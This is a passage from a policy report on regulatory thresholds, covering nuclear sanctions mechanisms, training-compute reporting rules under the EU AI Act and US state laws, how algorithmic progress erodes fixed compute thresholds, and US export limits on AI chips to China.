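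Iran has come closer to testing an automatic penalty. Under the 2015 agreement, a participant could complain to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. After Britain, France and Germany started a dispute procedure under the agreement in 2020, Iran said it might consider leaving the NPT. The three countries used the sanctions mechanism in August 2025, and the UN measures returned on 28 September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Warns US, E3 Against New IAEA Resolution*. More than a year later, Iran was still a party to the treaty.

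The sanctions seem to have reduced cooperation, because Iran cited them when it abandoned the Cairo agreement. But the strikes of June 2025 make it impossible to tell how much of Iran's refusal came from the sanctions. By 2020, the Board had reported four states to the Council for action, and only one of them, North Korea, left the treaty. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that automatic penalties are more likely to reduce inspectors' access than to make a state leave the treaty.

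A better argument for discretion is that leniency can encourage states to report their own breaches. The Board treated Romania, Libya and South Korea leniently after they reported theirs. If every breach led automatically to sanctions, a new government that discovered its predecessor's secret laboratory might not report it. An automatic rule would therefore work better if it applied to refusing access rather than to the original breach.

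Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed that the Security Council adopt a standing rule for any state found non-compliant. The state would have to give inspectors wider access for a limited time, and its nuclear material would stay under safeguards even if it left the NPT. The rule would give inspectors more powers before anyone was punished, and governments would agree to it before they knew which ally it might affect. The Council has never adopted it.

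Even an automatic penalty depends on governments to enforce it. The 2015 mechanism prevented a veto on restoring the sanctions, but it could not force Russia and China, which dispute its use, to apply them.

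## Writing a reporting threshold for training compute

Developers train an AI model by running examples through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correcting those numbers little by little. For a language model, the examples consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, and several governments use it to determine which developers must report to them. Like the drafters of the nuclear and chemical rules, these governments have had to decide what to count, how much of it triggers a duty, when notice is due and whom to exempt.

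### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets its main training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

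California and New York set a threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test, so the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

| Rule | Line | Who reports | What and when | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Notice within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that they will | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
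| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Developers of such models | A public report when they release a model; serious safety incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, who can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations, with the same revenue test | Large developers | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | That office and the attorney general |
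| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Developers and owners of clusters | Continuing reports, including on planned training | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, relying on company reports |

The EU requires developers to report when they exceed the training compute threshold. In California, developers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and, if it does, start publishing the required information. If a developer miscalculates its compute and wrongly concludes that it isn't covered, the state may have no reason to question that conclusion.

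Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call President Biden's 2023 executive order "the first living example of a compute threshold". The order's reporting threshold for clusters corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips. At half its theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order showed that compute reporting is workable, but adds that nobody has tested how accurate it would be if a company tried to mislead.

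The revenue test in California's SB 53 replaced the training-cost test in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. Because SB 53 tests the company's revenue instead of the model's cost, a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model as large as an established company's without having to publish the safety framework required of large developers. It would still have to publish a report on the model.

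### Why lawmakers count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Pistillo and colleagues defend using it mainly on practical grounds. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of compute, and a developer can estimate the amount before starting, whereas tests of dangerous abilities have to wait until there is a model to test. That much compute also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers.

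More compute predictably reduces a model's average error, but particular abilities are harder to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, because all-or-nothing marking hides gradual improvement. Under either explanation, a regulator can use a compute figure to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to predict which abilities they will have.

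Pistillo and colleagues accept this. They want to use the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. They also want a mechanism for updating it, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. I see no reason to use the threshold for anything more.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They offer two ways to estimate training compute. The shorter one works for many language models:

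C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens count each time.

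The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so multiplying by all their parameters would overstate the compute. Their developers have to count the operations the network actually performs.

The other method calculates compute from hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. The Commission's worked example uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and a utilisation of 50 percent. On those figures, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

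### A model close to the line

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4 percent below the EU threshold. This covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Developers then refine the model in post-training. If post-training adds 5 percent, the total comes to 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company must notify the Commission.

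Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on how training compute is defined. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring it, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The model is below the threshold if only that run counts, but above it under the AI Act, which uses the cumulative total.

The Commission also accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent. A company that reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could thus have used anything from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 12.5 × 10^24. Under the hardware method, a small change in the utilisation figure can move an honest estimate across the threshold. For 5.4 million H100 chip-hours, the estimate is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation and 1.02 × 10^25 at 53 percent.

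The notice is too coarse to show that a model is just above the threshold. Developers report compute to two significant digits, so 1.008 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25. That figure is exactly at the threshold, and the law covers only models above it.

An error of this size matters less than it would for plutonium. A model at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is hardly safer than one at 10.1 × 10^24, and the company could have lawfully stayed below the threshold by training on 7.5 trillion tokens. The drafters partly anticipated this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Like the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this power covers cases outside the numerical threshold, but only if someone notices them first.

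### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the developer must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines settle several cases.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
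| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other diagnosis | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the compute of training on one, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Adding this to the 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would bring the total to the threshold of 10^25. If the same data were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it. The Commission allows this because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text.

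Discarded samples, which count toward the threshold, are also hard to distinguish from failed experiments, which do not, because both leave unused data. Only the developer's own records would show whether it had been filtering a dataset or trying an idea that didn't work.

The guidelines count any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. This includes updates made during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts, although the guidelines do not name it. The attempts themselves resemble private synthetic data, so the same logic suggests counting the compute used to generate them too. Compute used to train a separate model to score the attempts does not count. California's law leaves less doubt because its definition names reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

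### When another company changes the model

Compute that a developer uses for later work on its own model counts toward the same total, whether before or after release. A different company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and 10 million dollars.

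Under the one-third rule, the outcome in the example depends on who does the post-training. If the original company adds the 5 percent, it must notify the Commission. If an independent customer does the same work, the original company's total stays at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the customer uses 4.8 × 10^23, far below the 3.2 × 10^24 that would make it responsible. Neither company reaches its threshold, although the finished model is the same. Several customers could also modify a model in turn, each staying below a third, much as a state might divert plutonium in small amounts.

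The limit is stricter if the customer cannot find out or estimate the original compute. For a model without systemic risk, it is then a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose. In the example, this is nearly a hundred times lower than the limit for a customer who knows the original compute, and the 5 percent modification would exceed it. The customer would take on a provider's duties for its changes, such as documentation.

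During drafting, the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. It raised the threshold to 10^23 after deciding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover.

### When notice is due

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use and notify the Commission if it later expects to cross it.

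This resembles the IAEA's revised Code 3.1, which made states report a plant when they decided to build it, and it has the same weakness, because the deadline depends on when a decision was made. The company in the example had to give notice before the run began if it planned its post-training from the outset, but could wait for months if it decided on the extra work only afterwards. An outsider would need the company's internal plans to tell which was true, though chip reservations and contracts are at least dated.

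Early notice also depends on the company's plans for the model. The AI Act applies to models that reach the EU market, and its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. A company that trains a very capable model and keeps it for its own research could therefore argue that it owes no notice. The Commission narrows this exception by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

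A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold can try to show that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. Releasing the model as open source brings no exemption above the threshold, although it removes some paperwork below it.

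### What a regulator can test

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Office can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

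The office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data. It does not list training compute among the subjects. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

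A regulator can check a compute figure fairly well if the developer has published the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. Meta released its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters and said that it had trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes to RTR, an Austrian regulator. Anyone with the model's files can count its parameters, but the files do not contain a count of the training tokens, so even this check depends partly on Meta's own statement.

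For a closed model, the regulator needs other records. Companies that rent out computing power already log chip types and chip-hours for billing, and Ansari thinks regulators could use these logs now. But each company sees only its own customers, and the logs do not cover a developer that owns its data centres. Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's activity but does not distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Utilisation, discarded data and the purpose of an experiment appear only in the developer's files.

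Pistillo and colleagues list among the advantages of compute that it can be verified after training. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has built an independent technical means of checking them. Both can be right. An auditor with full access to a company's logs could probably reconstruct a run, but no regulator has set up routine audits of this kind. Training also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors collect on cotton cloths. If a company left a whole run out of its records, the first clue might well come from an employee, as it came from defectors in the Soviet biological weapons programme. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers, although a false compute figure would not always count as one.

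## How a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Even if every developer counted its training compute honestly, a fixed threshold would gradually stop identifying the models that legislators had in mind. A given bomb design needs as much plutonium today as it did in the 1970s, when the IAEA set its threshold at eight kilograms. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is much better than one trained with the same amount in 2023, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

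A developer can therefore end up below the threshold without trying to avoid it. Training is expensive, so companies adopt methods that give the same result for less money, and customers like small models because they are cheap to run. A company trying to escape the law would use the same methods. In either case, a model with the abilities the law was meant to cover reaches the market without the regulator being notified. The regulator also can't accuse the developer of a violation, because a developer below the threshold has broken no rule.

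### The same ability for less compute

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The term is a little misleading, because much of the reduction may come from better training data.

Estimates differ widely on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Anson Ho and others (2024) put the reduction at about 3 times a year, based on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6 times. The highest figures, 16 to 60 times, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development.

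The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction | What the estimate covers | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | The most capable models | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 times | Catching up with earlier models, median | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
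| 60 times | Catching up, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

The European Union adopted its threshold in June 2024, and the AI Office could begin enforcing the duties attached to it in August 2026. Even if the compute needed to match a given model fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would have fallen about tenfold between those dates.

The estimate of 6 times rests on a simple equation. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score for each model, and assumed that the score follows

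C = k × log F + b

Let k be how much capability rises with training compute, and b the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute for the same score. With estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that is about 6 times less. But k could be measured in only three families of models, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. One family gives a reduction of 4 times a year and another gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

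MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can match an ability others have already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. For each score, the analysis tracked how the least compute needed to reach it fell over time. The rate of decline ranged from about 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, depending on the score. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the estimate of 6 times, argued that this wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks. He still agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

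*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Nobody knows the rate to within even a factor of ten, but any rate near the middle of that range would make a fixed threshold badly out of date within two or three years.

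Dividing a compute threshold by the gain in algorithmic efficiency may exaggerate what small developers can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. Ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 for runs of around 10^16 FLOP, compared with thousands for the largest runs. Most of the gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, a method that saves a great deal of compute at 10^25 FLOP may save much less at 10^23. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the authors had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

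Some models trained with less compute than the EU threshold already perform well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 65.9 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Shah expected that within a year some developer would match that score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

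### Training a small model on a large one's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student learns from worked answers rather than raw text, so it needs far less computation to reach a similar level. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Evidence about recent models is less direct, since companies rarely publish how they made them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on a test of general knowledge, but distillation is only one possible reason.

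Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a teacher model with a trillion parameters. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of examples, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those examples, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The EU's counting rules exclude the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the EU could still designate such a student on the basis of benchmarks.

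Distillation matters less if the regulator has already examined the teacher model, because the regulator then has a fair idea of what the student can do. It matters more if the developer never released the teacher, or if a different company trained the student on answers it collected from the teacher.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Until recently, most developers of language models spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From September 2024, they learned to use reinforcement learning much more effectively. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new techniques let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though Epoch AI calls this a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

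A model may fall below a fixed threshold even if the law counts all the compute used for reinforcement learning. A model that once needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training was at about five times the EU threshold of 10^25. If it now needs only a tenth of the pre-training and the same amount of post-training, the total is 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold.

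GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known example of the shift. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the generation before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Epoch AI attributes the choice to competition, without mentioning reporting rules. In its account, OpenAI needed a better model quickly, and reinforcement learning on a smaller model was the fastest way to get one.

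The reduction in training compute may not last, because developers increased this kind of post-training so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold would then detect the growth in compute again, but the models would be more capable than before.

Fine-tuning by other companies uses even less compute. Ansari says it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original pre-training compute, far below the one-third at which the Commission would hold the company doing the fine-tuning responsible for the modified model.

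### Extra computation when a model answers

A finished model can also do better if it computes for longer during inference, which is when the model is run. For example, it may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best one. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference.

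According to a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the ten-benchmark index when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first, with the same training compute both times. That nine-point gain is nearly two of the five-point steps on the MIRI analysis's scale of scores.

The possible increase in inference compute is very large. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) shows results from one reasoning test that kept improving as inference compute increased 10,000-fold. It also notes that models reach plateaus. A GPT-4-level model could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more compute until engineers had worked out how.

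Legislators could add inference to the total, but then the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how long each ran it. The developer would not know the total when it released the model, and would never know it if customers ran copies on their own chips. However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of inference, only large clusters can supply it, and governments may already be watching those. This is less reassuring when a malicious user needs only a few good answers.

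These effects overlap, so it would be wrong to multiply them together. The MIRI estimate, for example, already includes post-training and some distillation.

### The argument over compute as a proxy

Critics had argued against compute thresholds before most of this evidence existed. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but those effects appear far below either threshold. She also pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which beat BLOOM with 4.5 percent as many parameters.

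BLOOM was about two years older than Aya 23, so the comparison shows how fast methods improve, not that compute stops mattering among models built at the same time with the same methods. Hooker also headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* drew on her essay to advise policymakers. That is a reason to read the essay with some care, but later evidence has supported her on post-training and inference.

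Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept the criticisms and make more modest claims for them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler describe compute as one tool among many, used as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They consider the question of whether capability thresholds are better "misguided" because regulators can use both. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate risks well themselves.

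Testing models more closely once they cross the compute threshold answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly, but only when the threshold catches too many models. The closer test can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but it doesn't catch a dangerous model below it, because no one is required to submit that model for testing.

The defence therefore depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, noted that the leading language models had consistently been those with the largest training runs. GPT-5 broke that pattern, at least for a time. A weaker claim is still plausible: new dangers will appear first in models well above 10^25 FLOP, since leading companies have far more compute than anyone else. But regulators would have little time to act before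 those abilities spread. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

### Revising the number or tying it to the frontier

Revising the threshold regularly is the obvious remedy, but the two trends call for opposite changes. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, while growth in the largest training runs, about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a reason to raise it so that regulators are not overwhelmed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise the threshold quickly, and the EU can already raise or lower its own. Companies can exploit these conflicting reasons by pressing for the increase and contesting every reduction. They can also finish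 a training run just before a lower threshold takes effect.

Another approach defines the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a fairly steady count, though the paper's range for any given year is 6 to 35.

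When a threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, one company can move it for everyone. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's model at 4 × 10^26 is no longer covered, although it is no less dangerous. A company could also influence the threshold by keeping its largest run secret. Hooker proposed a variant that sets the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and uses an index of several measures instead of compute alone, but developers could shift that percentile by releasing many small models.

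### Testing abilities or counting money and users

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed effects promising but notes practical problems, and it recommends against using compute alone. A test comes too late to prevent the training and covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Benchmark scores also depend heavily on the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of inference, as Ho and colleagues note. A developer that wanted a low score could test the model with little inference and sell it with much more. It could also train the model to do badly on the tested subjects.

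Thoroughly testing all of the thousands of new models would be too expensive, so the regulator also needs a cheap criterion for deciding in advance which ones to test. Compute is still a reasonable candidate. A compute threshold and testing work best together if the regulator can also test a model below the threshold when there is some other sign of danger.

Rules could instead apply to companies above a certain size or level of spending, which would account for growth in development that a threshold on the final training run can miss. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development, including experiments, probably took more compute. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

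The California report calls general company-level thresholds undesirable for now. They would cover a large firm's harmless products and miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. A company could stay below a spending limit by dividing the work among affiliates or having a partner pay for the computing. A fixed dollar limit would also allow more computing as computing gets cheaper.

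The number of users is another possible trigger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that usage statistics can track risk well but may be hard to obtain. They are available only after release, and they would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A developer could also keep its count low by licensing the model to several distributors.

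### What a low threshold costs

A government worried about small models could set the threshold very low. To keep pace with a sixfold reduction each year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. About 1,000 H100 chips could do that much training in a week. The new threshold would also be close to the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose, so the heaviest duties would apply to nearly every general-purpose language model.

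Many more models will exceed the threshold even if it stays the same. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The count includes models that the EU does not regulate, such as those released only in China, but their database omits less prominent models.

How much harm a threshold does by covering too many models depends on what the rule requires. If a company only has to register its model, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues, the main downside is some extra paperwork. That seems right for large companies, though less so for a university group without a legal department. It also burdens regulators, because governments are short of technical staff and reviewing harmless models leaves them less time for dangerous ones. If the rule requires outside evaluations or delays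 a release, the burden grows quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds partly because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That advantage disappears if the threshold is low.

The erosion of a compute threshold does the most harm if crossing the threshold is forbidden. Barnett describes a possible international regime that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, and accepts that governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved. To slow that decline, the regime would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and officials might regularly interview researchers about their work. Restricting this research would address the cause of the erosion, but it would extend control from a few very large training runs to ordinary computer science, where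 a harmless improvement and a dangerous one can be the same piece of work.

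## Export limits on AI chips: compliant designs, smuggling and rented access

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and officials can count chips more easily than arithmetic operations. Since October 2022 the United States has used performance limits to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. No other threshold on an AI input has such a well-documented record. The limits are one state's rules rather than a treaty. China never agreed to them, and no international body inspects for compliance. Selling the restricted chips within China is not illegal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Unlike Iraq and Syria, a Chinese company that buys one is not breaking a promise, though whoever shipped it to China may have committed a crime under American law.

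### Two limits in October 2022

The limits first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, known as BIS, runs export controls in the US Commerce Department. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing:** a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.
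- **Connection:** a total of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips.

BIS presumed it would refuse most licences, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Connection speed matters because developers split a large training run across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips are idle for part of the time.

Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a processing score of 624 × 8, or 4,992. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same processing speed but connections of only 400 gigabytes per second. It also slowed the connections of the newer H100, whose processing score is more than three times the limit, to make the H800 for China. The H800 kept all of the H100's speed for AI work.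 Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers hardly use.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
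| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Nvidia openly designed the A800 and H800 to stay below a limit that BIS had published, so selling them broke no rule. A developer that trains a model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP is in the same position. Smuggling is different because the seller ships a chip that the rule forbids and has to hide the shipment.

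### Total performance, density and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough by itself to require a licence if it reached 4,800. This ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800.

The new rule also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without this test, a manufacturer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, for the buyer to combine. Sellers also had to notify BIS before shipping weaker chips if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

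Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both of those thresholds. It had about 85 percent less processing power than the H100, but its connections were as fast and its memory was faster. When a language model generates an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. For that work, the H20's performance was much closer to the H100's than its TPP was.

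In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that by April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s. That would be roughly 1.5 million chips.

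Ansari points out that a limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many weaker chips a buyer can combine. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries at a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. But the H20 and other chips below the control threshold did not count towards the cap, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

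### The H200 decision

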